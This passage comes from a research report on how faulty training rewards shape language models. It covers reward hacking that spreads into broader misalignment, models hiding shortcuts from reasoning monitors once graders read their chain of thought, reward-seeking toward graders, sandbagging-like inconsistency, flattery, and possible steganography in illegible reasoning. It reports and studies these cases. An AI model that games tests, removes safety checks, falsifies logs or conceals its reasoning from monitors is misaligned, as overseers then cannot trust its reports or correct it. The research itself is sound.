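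The updates in the last step teach the model to write such reasoning without being told the guess. The reasoning began to include sentences like "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. The models still hacked 79% of the time on average, down from 87%. Most of that drop came from gpt-oss-120b, which learned to exceed the word limit only 45% of the time.

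The remedy also caused false alarms. The score that combines detection with false alarms rose from 0.17 to 0.59, but without false alarms it would have been close to the detection rate. The problem was worst in the judging task. People had liked the paired answers equally, so the correct description of the true reward was to aim for a tie regardless of quality. The monitor mistook reasoning that followed this description for cheating, although the model was doing what the developers wanted.

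This improves coherence, but only to a limited extent. A model that reasons about producing a bug and then writes a buggy program is more consistent than one that reasons about correctness and then writes the same program, but the user gets the bug in both cases.

### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on insecure code could make it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations, it is called emergent misalignment. They used supervised training on worked examples, which involved no reward.

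In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025; a different team from the one whose survey of reward hacking appears earlier) produced the effect by training the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, or insecure code. As training went on, the models behaved worse on unrelated questions, and a version without safety training got much worse. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one such model listed theft, fraud and hacking.

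The model's reasoning matched its answer well. Before listing the crimes, the model considered which rules applied and decided to play a character without them. In other reasoning, these models referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number and can't describe a character, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on a representation of such a character that the model already has.

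Rewarding bad advice pushes a model toward bad behaviour more directly than rewarding a trick that passes a test, and the evidence on the effects of rewarding such tricks is mixed. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) found strong effects. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the researchers used real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, and the trained models sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) reported that bad behaviour spread in a similar way after training on demonstrations of cheating on harmless tasks.

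Attempts to reproduce this with open models gave less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute trained Olmo and gpt-oss models on programming-contest problems. The models reliably learned to cheat, but only some runs produced broader misbehaviour, and the researchers say they picked their most alarming transcripts by hand. The result was more clearly negative in the study that summarises this work, where reinforcement learning taught models hacks that depended on the context but did not produce broad misalignment.

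Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a steadier effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail and a cheat could pass. The prompt hinted at how to cheat. By the end of training, models that had discovered cheating did it almost every time. The researchers averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague to expand its own role. This average rose when cheating took hold, but not in runs where the model never discovered it.

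The score stayed low when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable. Those models cheated on the tests too, but they ended up close to models that had never learned to cheat. Since the reward was the same, the spread must depend on more than the reward. The instructions given alongside it apparently affect what the model learns from being rewarded. (Golechha and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt on their models and found no measurable benefit.)

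Jose and Stastny also tried to teach this acceptance in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably and maintained that view in debates. Yet when it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A model's statements about its behaviour can therefore conflict with how it later behaves, even when each answer is internally consistent.

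The OpenAI team's experiment on test-hacking falls between the positive and negative results. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family. One was trained with a weak grader that let it alter the tests, and it learned to cheat about 80% of the time. The other was trained with a stricter grader and almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main test for broad misalignment, but the cheating copy more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its objective. This seems the most informative of these comparisons for ordinary training, because the copies did the same kind of tasks and differed in how well the grader caught cheating. It suggests that learning to cheat can make a model dishonest about its work without making it broadly misaligned.

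### Incoherent answers that the scores leave out

Studies of emergent misalignment usually discard incoherent answers before counting the misaligned ones. This is reasonable for measuring misalignment, since a garbled answer can look misaligned by accident, but it removes the answers that matter for this report.

A common method is to have another AI model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores low on alignment and above about 50 on coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows why the coherence condition matters. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity in a direction associated with misbehaviour, the misalignment rate first rose and then fell, but it fell only because the text had become incoherent. At the strongest push, every answer that was still coherent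 was misaligned.

The studies differ in how they handle incoherence:

| Study | Treatment of incoherent output |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Drew new answers to replace incoherent ones; used the last checkpoint below set limits |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Required a coherence score of at least 50 |
| Jose and Stastny | None of the ten measures in the score covers readability |
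| Howe and Carroll | Penalised badly formatted responses during training |
| Yan and Hewitt | Gave −1 to badly formatted or unfinished responses during training |

In the first of these studies, as the o3-mini models learned to give inaccurate answers, later checkpoints became more incoherent as well as more misaligned. Wang and colleagues therefore used the latest checkpoint in which fewer than 5% of answers were garbled or off-topic and fewer than 15% were incoherent in a looser sense that included refusals and absurd replies.

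This is evidence that incoherence can rise when a commercial reasoning model is trained with a deliberately wrong reward. It doesn't show how much of the rise the wrong reward caused. Long training with a correct reward could also increase incoherence, and testing this would require the incoherence rates of the models rewarded for accurate answers.

The loose category also includes replies whose text doesn't break down. One reply to a question about keeping a neighbour off the lawn absurdly recommends a bear trap and guards from a role-playing game, but its sentences make sense. Another model, asked for help with a hangover, wrote a Python function about ingredients. The researchers found that models trained on code for too long tended to answer all sorts of questions with code. By contrast, their advice-trained and reward-hacking models had low levels of incoherence, and their training didn't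 need to be stopped early.

Fine-tuning can make a model incoherent without any reward. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers and code written by people. Incoherence and misalignment rose together, sometimes within ten training steps, and correct, harmless material had nearly the same effect as faulty material. Both problems became less common when GPT-4o first reworded the training answers slightly, often in barely noticeable ways. The likely cause was unfamiliar phrasing rather than mistakes in the content.

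*Position* (2026) gives figures for another case with harmless data. Its researchers trained models on examples of aesthetic or scatological preferences and collected 1,200 answers from each:

| Training data | Incoherent answers removed | Misaligned, of coherent answers | Misaligned, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 282 (24%) | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Scatological preferences | 161 (13%) | 4.5% | 3.9% |

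The filter removed several times as many answers as the study counted as misaligned. Fine-tuned models aren't typically this incoherent, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, every answer from the fine-tuned models in the main causal tests passed the coherence filter. A model can thus stay fluent while becoming thoroughly misaligned, and training on harmless data can still make a model fairly incoherent.

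A study that IBM presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 found that a wrong reward made text worse for readers. IBM Research's article *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained to write summaries and rewarded for word overlap with a reference text. The models earned high scores with summaries that people would find much less useful or coherent. The article gives no rates, so it isn't clear whether "less coherent" means broken sentences or merely a poor selection of facts.

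### Good behaviour that depends on the setting

Misbehaviour that appears in only some settings is easier to connect with brittleness. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. They then asked the models general questions, with or without an instruction to put the answer in a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

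| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Changing the format but not the question raised GPT-4o's share of bad answers from almost zero to more than one in five. A topic can also trigger bad answers. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which contained fish, and all the fish recipes also contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

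Further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples removed the bad behaviour on ordinary questions but not on questions with coding cues. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully restored good behaviour after training on insecure code, but their test questions might have missed bad behaviour that such cues would still trigger.

These experiments all used supervised training, so they show that a model can attach bad behaviour to a narrow cue, but not that a wrong reward makes it do so. The closest test with a reward is another of IBM's experiments, in which models saw harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. According to IBM Research, the models learned to behave safely in the style used for testing and unsafely in the style of real users, relying on how a prompt was written instead of what it asked for. Anthropic's study of production training had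 a similar outcome. Dubiński and colleagues note that the misbehaviour in that study became dependent on context after further training on human feedback.

In IBM's experiments, models that learned to exploit one loophole generally became better at finding loopholes in other tasks, and student models trained on a cheating model's outputs also cheated more. IBM's researchers describe the rewards as correct and blame loopholes in the surrounding environment. Under the definition used here, the rewards were distorted because models could earn them by cheating. In one game, models reported whether their own answers were right, and these reports were seldom checked, so claiming success was always advantageous.

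But a model can also become brittle under a correct reward. A well-known program was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The reward for getting the coin was accurate, yet the program learned to run to the right, which fails when someone moves the coin. The problem came from training levels that never separated the two goals.

### Pursuing the grader's approval

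Behaviour that changes with the setting could also be consistent with a goal the tester hasn't considered. A model might be honest when it expects honesty to be rewarded and dishonest when it expects dishonesty to be. This would look like brittleness to the tester, even though the model was seeking reward in both cases.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking when it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model worked this out in its reasoning and answered 4, which is wrong but follows from that reasoning.

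Reasoning that openly mentions the grader is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down. So the researchers changed the beliefs and watched the behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about a harmless choice in programming, whether to write a list comprehension or a for-loop. In one set of documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as the developer, wants loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is then

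$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader rewards it}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader rewards loops})$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Without another authority to compare with the grader, a model's use of comprehensions might simply reflect how often the documents mention them, or the model's inference that users like them.

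Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's willingness to break a promise or falsify a log depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than the early checkpoint's did.

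They also tested the measure on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. This training raised the gap for gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose far less for Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the hacking less deeply.

The method depends on invented documents, and Jose and Stastny found that such documents can change what a model says without changing what it learns from later training. But they had more success with new associations than with old ones. For example, when a model had read that reward hackers judge ethical questions by their consequences, it judged them that way more often after learning to hack. An invented grader's taste in programming style is also new to a model, so the measure is probably fairly reliable there. Its reliability is more doubtful for honesty, about which a model already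 has many associations.

A model that hacks its reward isn't necessarily seeking reward. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model could learn the fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without any notion of a grader. A model could also be highly reward-seeking and never cheat, if it believed that the grader would catch it. If a new checker stopped rewarding skipped tests, a model with the fixed habit would keep skipping them, while a reward-seeking model that had been skipping them would stop once it learned of the change.

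Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models tend to seek the appearance of success, mainly because of how training grades tasks that are hard to check. This behaviour would be a coherent result of a distorted reward, and filters for garbled text would not detect it. The author is unsure how much of the problem would remain if today's training tasks were graded perfectly, since the structure of some tasks may favour apparent success.

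## Case reports from the training of commercial models

Companies train commercial models on many tasks and rewards at once, and seldom train a second copy to find out what one faulty reward did. Usually someone notices strange output and works backwards to a cause. The resulting case reports are weaker evidence than a paired comparison, but most of what is publicly known about accidental reward errors in the largest models comes from them.

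### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the company's tests of the model, includes excerpts from a training transcript about the area of a triangle. The model derives −½S = −12, so S must be 24, but it writes 48. It notices the mistake, redoes the step, gets 24 and then gives 48 again. It complains that "I keep writing 48 by accident", switches to capital letters and blames a demon. Finally, it multiplies both sides by −2 and correctly gets 24, but puts 48 in the box for the final answer.

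Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had already seen it while training Opus 4.5. It combines self-contradiction with a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. It differs from ordinary revision because the model never finds a fault in the answer 24. The sentences are grammatical and on topic, so a filter for nonsense would probably miss them.

The answer key for this problem was wrong, and training had given a higher reward for 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels like this one. It attributes this to the model having internalised the wrong answer, which then conflicted with its correct reasoning.

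An answer-only reward makes this plausible. On this problem, any response that boxes 48 gets the reward, whatever its working says, and boxing 24 gets nothing. On thousands of other problems the labels are right and sound algebra is rewarded, so training preserves the model's ability to get from −½S = −12 to 24. The model can then most easily increase its reward by learning an exception for this one problem. Training might even reinforce the thrashing, since a response full of shouting still gets the full reward if it ends with a boxed 48.

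It is less clear why the model keeps failing after it has identified the mistake. One possibility is that each error adds another 48 to the text the model is continuing, which makes the next 48 more likely, much as a repeated word becomes easier to predict.

### Looking inside the model for the source of 48

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity on this transcript. Researchers can break this activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a word the model is about to write. An attribution graph traces an output back to the features that contributed to it. In this case, the graph traced the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement.

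The feature is active before any working, which suggests that the model recognised the problem and already had an answer. If the model had instead made a slip in its algebra, such as doubling 12 twice, the cause should lie in the working.

A second tool gave a similar result. It was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. When applied to a token in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Because the oracle is a language model, some of the description may be a plausible guess.

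These results are good evidence that the model had memorised 48, at least in this transcript, but they don't show where it learned the answer. A web page with the same mistake could have produced similar results, and the link to reinforcement learning is inferred from the record of the wrong label. Looking for the "say 48" feature in a checkpoint from before the model trained on this problem would help distinguish the two explanations.

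Anthropic found features related to panic, frustration and embarrassment over mistakes in many of these episodes, but the features are weaker evidence about the cause. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, including many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. Anthropic also interviewed the model, and one instance described something outside its reasoning as overriding its computation. This description matches the diagnosis, but it may not be independent evidence, because Anthropic had shown the model drafts of the system card in some interviews.

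### How much "often" can prove

Anthropic reports no count of thrashing on problems with right and wrong labels. "Often" could therefore describe a strong link or a weak one, depending on how common wrong labels are in the training data. Suppose that 60% of thrashing cases involved a wrong label. The implied effect of a wrong label would then be:

| Share of all training problems with wrong labels | Thrashing on a wrongly labelled problem, compared with a correctly labelled one |
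|---|---|
| 2% | 74 times as likely |
| 10% | 14 times as likely |
| 30% | 3.5 times as likely |
| 60% | Equally likely |

The last row is plausible, since Zhu and Kang had to correct 62% of their database examples. Anthropic's labels probably contain far fewer errors.

The way people find wrong labels could also exaggerate the link. Objections in capital letters in a model's output give someone a reason to check the answer key, which might go unchecked if the model had simply written 48.

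Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect much of it outside training. That fits the explanation, because users rarely enter the exact problems a model was trained on. Less obvious damage is still possible, such as a model answering a closely related problem wrongly without any sign of distress.

### Thrashing without a wrong label

Anthropic revised its explanation two months later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to selected partners. The company estimates that thrashing occurs in around 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. Anthropic gives no cause for the drop.

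In most of these cases the model recovers and gives the user the right answer. Occasionally it abandons the attempt and returns something empty, such as an empty list. The boxed 48 is therefore not typical, at least for Mythos Preview.

In one of the new cases, the model tried to write one variable name in code and kept writing another. Anthropic reports no wrong label in that case. It now says that wrong labels are not always the cause, and that the model may be memorising sequences of text more broadly, not just answers. Pretraining on code that repeats the same names thousands of times could plausibly teach such a sequence without any reward.

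This weakens the argument that the reward caused the thrashing but doesn't refute it. A wrong answer key can probably teach a model to produce a sequence that conflicts with its reasoning, but a sound reward or pretraining might do so too. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with 24 in the answer key and the other with 48, and compare how often each thrashes.

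Anthropic also averaged the model's internal activity over 40 examples. Representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high through the thrashing and returned to normal once it recovered, while representations of calm did the reverse. So thrashing looks like an episode with a beginning and an end rather than a general decay in the model's text, though the measurements don't identify what triggers it.

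Two other Mythos Preview transcripts show long loops of a different kind. In the first, someone asked the model to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved as stated. The model quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway. It then fell back on a trivial case with the free variables set to zero, went over this approach 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect proof. In the second, a command-line tool returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to get around the fault before apologising.

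A reward for proving something unprovable is distorted, because no honest proof can earn it. Anthropic does not connect either loop to a particular reward, but it says that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and fix badly framed training tasks. An impossible task may be as likely to cause strange output as a wrong answer key, and may be harder to spot in a list of labels.

### OpenAI's goblins

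OpenAI's best-documented case began with complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. Staff checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include those. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for a cause.

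The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it.

This alone doesn't implicate the reward. The Nerdy setting worked through a prompt that told the model to be playful with language, and a playful model might choose odd metaphors without any training to do so. OpenAI needed evidence about the scores themselves, so it used its coding agent, Codex, to run a matched comparison:

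1. Take outputs from reinforcement learning that contain "goblin" or "gremlin".
2. Find outputs to the same task that contain neither word.
3. Compare the scores that each reward gave to the two groups.

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit, scoring outputs that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comes close to directly measuring training pressure, because in the earlier formula a trait spreads when answers with it score higher on average than answers without it.

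The comparison keeps the task fixed but lets the rest of the answer vary. An output that mentions a goblin may also be livelier throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour lively answers. If so, goblins spread because they accompanied something OpenAI wanted. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun in the same answer and scoring it again would show whether the reward favoured the word itself. The 76.2% is a share of datasets and does not measure how large the advantage was in each.

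OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. The company tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions tripled with the prompt, they also roughly tripled without it, though from a much lower starting point.

The habit could also spread through a model's own outputs, which developers often use as worked examples for later training. A tic that one reward has encouraged can then come back as an example of good writing. OpenAI searched the worked examples for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than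 GPT-5.4 had.

There is good evidence that the reward favoured these outputs and that the habit spread to other settings. It is less clear how much of the spread came from parameters that all settings share and how much from reused outputs. Training one model on the same examples with the creatures filtered out, and another without the Nerdy reward, would distinguish the two causes.

### Whether a verbal tic is incoherence

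A goblin in a metaphor doesn't make a response incoherent by the definitions used here. The sentence is readable, the answer follows from the reasoning, and the response doesn't contradict itself. OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as harmless or even charming. The problem appears only across many responses, so counting repeated phrases within each one would miss it.

A stronger form of the same habit could make the text break down. The over-optimised summaries of Stiennon and colleagues also relied on stock expressions, which dominated the text until it was no longer grammatical. The goblin mentions were far less severe. If they had begun to appear in legal advice or computer code where they made no sense, readers might reasonably have called the text incoherent.

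The tic is also nearly the opposite of brittleness, since it carried over to prompts where nobody had rewarded it.

The goblin case is good evidence of how a small, unwanted trait can grow in a commercial model, but it only weakly supports the claim that distorted rewards cause incoherence. OpenAI notes that no failed evaluation or jump in a training metric pointed to the cause. If answers that switched languages happened to score slightly higher under one reward, switching could spread in the same way, though people would probably complain sooner.

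### Flattery from user ratings

OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and in May it described the user ratings in the reward as one of several causes. The update had combined the ratings with other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, and OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Mixing rewards could plausibly have caused this distortion, since a mostly useful signal can still do harm when it gets too much weight. But because OpenAI changed several things at once, the public evidence isn't enough to determine how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

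The model's output was fluent despite this failure. A model can congratulate someone on a terrible business idea in excellent prose and give reasons that support its conclusion. The model had also done well on standard tests before the launch, which is unsurprising if they measured ability and general preference, because a flattering answer can do well on both.

Flattery can look like inconsistency when people with different opinions ask the same question. If one user calls a plan brilliant and another calls it foolish, a sufficiently sycophantic model will agree with both. Its judgement of the plan reverses after a small change in wording, which counts as brittleness even though its policy of agreeing with the user has not changed. Measuring this brittleness in GPT-4o would require running paired prompts on the model from before and after the update, but the public accounts of the incident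 rest mostly on striking individual replies.

### Graders that read the reasoning by accident

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported mistakenly giving a grader access to a model's written reasoning, but they differ greatly in how much evidence they have of the consequences.

The clearest measurements come from a small Google run that applied misdirected pressure against shortcuts and was not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. As this share rose, signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, according to the passage that Cheng quotes, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.

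These figures fit together if the 26% reflects a rise in the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would then be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth, much less than the 61% fall in the associated words. Perhaps the model kept mentioning most of its shortcuts but in fewer or milder words. If so, counting words exaggerates how much the reasoning concealed.

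Google also had an approximate control, a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the misdirected pressure caused the mentions to disappear. It doesn't establish that the pressure caused more shortcuts, because the model might have learned those from the rest of its training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

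In a case published in May 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect graders that could read the reasoning, ran it on the past training of released models and found several. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, such a grader had scored 1.5% of the responses in the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* summarises the two arguments that this did little harm. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. OpenAI reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that measure unaffected, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

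The reviewer mostly agreed, but described a kind of damage that these checks would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected responses, and the grader gave lower scores only to those. That would be about 15 responses in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The average scores would hardly change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

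OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much training it takes before graded reasoning changes. All but one used more graded samples than any released model had, and none changed the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. This is reassuring about those properties, but the result may not hold for a habit that appears once in a thousand responses.

Anthropic's exposures were larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, but these were concentrated near the end of training, where they may have had more influence on the finished model. A third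 case, in Opus 4, seems to have resulted from unclear priorities about whether to avoid grading the reasoning.

| Case | Reasoning exposed to the grader | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google, small run | Yes, with pressure against shortcuts | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of responses in the affected training | None in the grader's scores or the overall measure |
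| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, earlier error | Fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late | Unknown |

Reasoning that a grader can read may have little effect on the score, as seems to have been mostly the case at OpenAI, and the reward is then barely distorted. The reasoning evidently did affect the scores from Google's grader, which probably matters more than the share of training affected. So the larger percentage at Anthropic doesn't imply more damage. Redwood Research guesses that Claude models do reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's, but mainly because Claude models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so ordinary training on the answers may also shape the reasoning.

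None of these cases shows that grading the reasoning made the text break down or contradict itself. The model leaves things out, which is at most a weak form of reasoning–answer mismatch. Graders might prefer tidy reasoning, which would make visible incoherence rarer. If a grader marks down a response for switching between 24 and 48, for example, a model could learn to write 48 without the switching. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had some of their reasoning exposed to graders, so the published rates of thrashing may understate how often a model gives a memorised answer instead of the one it calculated.

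### What companies' own reports can prove

A single well-documented transcript is enough to prove that a behavior is possible. The triangle problem shows that a leading commercial model, after training with a wrong label, can calculate one answer and give a different one as its final boxed answer. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented such an unflattering example.

Published cases can't show how common these problems are, because outsiders see only the cases that a company noticed and chose to publish. Thrashing is easy to notice because the output contains protests in capital letters, and mentions of goblins are easy to count once somebody thinks of counting them. Developers have much less reason to investigate when a model has learned a wrong answer but its output looks normal. Published cases therefore probably make distorted rewards look more likely to cause bizarre output, and less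 likely to cause plain mistakes, than they really are. Companies could also keep the worst examples private to avoid embarrassment, which would have the opposite effect.

A company's silence about training errors is weak evidence that it made none. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's errors, it praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning away from the reward. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had discovered the problem only after building a tool to look for it, so it hadn't necessarily hidden anything.

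Outside review can lead a company to disclose more. OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its study, and after the reviewer complained that crucial information was missing, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions. Redwood still judged that how convincing the study is depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. It looks very reasonable to readers who accept the company's unexplained assurances, somewhat weaker to those who count only the published evidence, and unconvincing to those who suspect selective reporting. A firmer conclusion would require, among other facts, the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive.

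The missing facts about answer thrashing seem easier to publish. Anthropic could draw a random sample of training problems, have people check the labels without seeing the model's responses, and report how often the model thrashed on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems. The sample would have to be large because thrashing occurs in only around 1 in 10,000 transcripts, but a program can easily find it, so people would only need to check the labels.

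## Surveys of unreadable reasoning, inconsistent answers and guessing

A company's case report covers one model and whatever its staff happened to notice. In a survey, researchers ask many finished models the same questions and count how often each shows a symptom, which gives a better idea of how common the symptom is. A survey is weaker evidence about causes, because finished models differ in their pretraining data, size, worked examples and safety training as well as in their rewards, and developers publish little about most of these.

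### Reasoning that decays into gibberish

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using an AI judge to grade how readable the reasoning was. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, describe the judge as looking for text without meaning. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave perfectly coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was noticeably more readable.

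Comparing the reasoning with the answer in one response is more informative than comparing companies, because the model's size and pretraining are the same for both parts. The contrast fits the earlier argument that a reward for the final answer leaves the reasoning unscored. But the two parts also differ in other ways. Developers train models on many examples of clear answers, and an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning, so it has less chance to become incoherent.

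Jose found that reasoning was less readable on harder questions, and that it tended to be less readable in larger models than in smaller ones trained the same way. To test whether the unreadable parts helped the models answer, he cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility and had the models answer from what was left, which reduced their accuracy by 53%.

That suggests the gibberish helps, but the cut also removes any readable working that comes after it. A useful control would be to cut equally long, fully readable reasoning at the same point and see how far accuracy falls. Rephrasing the illegible passages reportedly restored performance in some cases, which would mean those passages contained ideas that ordinary words could express.

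Jose considers several explanations for the odd text. It might be steganography, meaning deliberately hidden information. It might be vestigial, meaning that training reinforced it because it happened to accompany right answers. Or it might be some other by-product of training. The vestigial explanation matches the earlier formula for how traits spread. But purely vestigial text could be deleted without loss, so the 53% drop suggests that this explanation is incomplete, unless the drop came from losing readable working.

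### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

Roytburg and colleagues measure something different, which is whether a weaker model can make use of the reasoning:

1. Take a problem that all the large models solved, along with one model's reasoning.
2. Give a small model the first few per cent of the reasoning and let it finish the problem.
3. Repeat this with longer and longer portions.
4. Average the small model's accuracy over all the portions.

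If the small model's accuracy is 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% after each successive quarter of the reasoning, the score is 55%. If it stays at 10% until the last quarter and then jumps to 90%, the score is 30%, because most of the reasoning did not help.

They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Some of the results look odd beside Jose's:

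| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 11th |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12th |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4th |

R1 and QwQ, which often wrote gibberish in Jose's tests, rank near the top in the second survey. The surveys may not conflict, because the second scores only problems that every large model solved, and Jose found that gibberish is more common on hard questions. R1 and QwQ also write at length, and longer reasoning tends to give a small model more information to use. A response that contains some nonsense can still spell out every step, including those that a weaker model needs and a terse, grammatical response might skip.

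The two models at the bottom, gpt-oss-120b and Magistral-Small, come from families whose answers relatively often stayed the same when *RFEval* altered their reasoning. Both results would make sense if these models do much of their reasoning without writing it down. This is a guess, because neither test observes unwritten reasoning.

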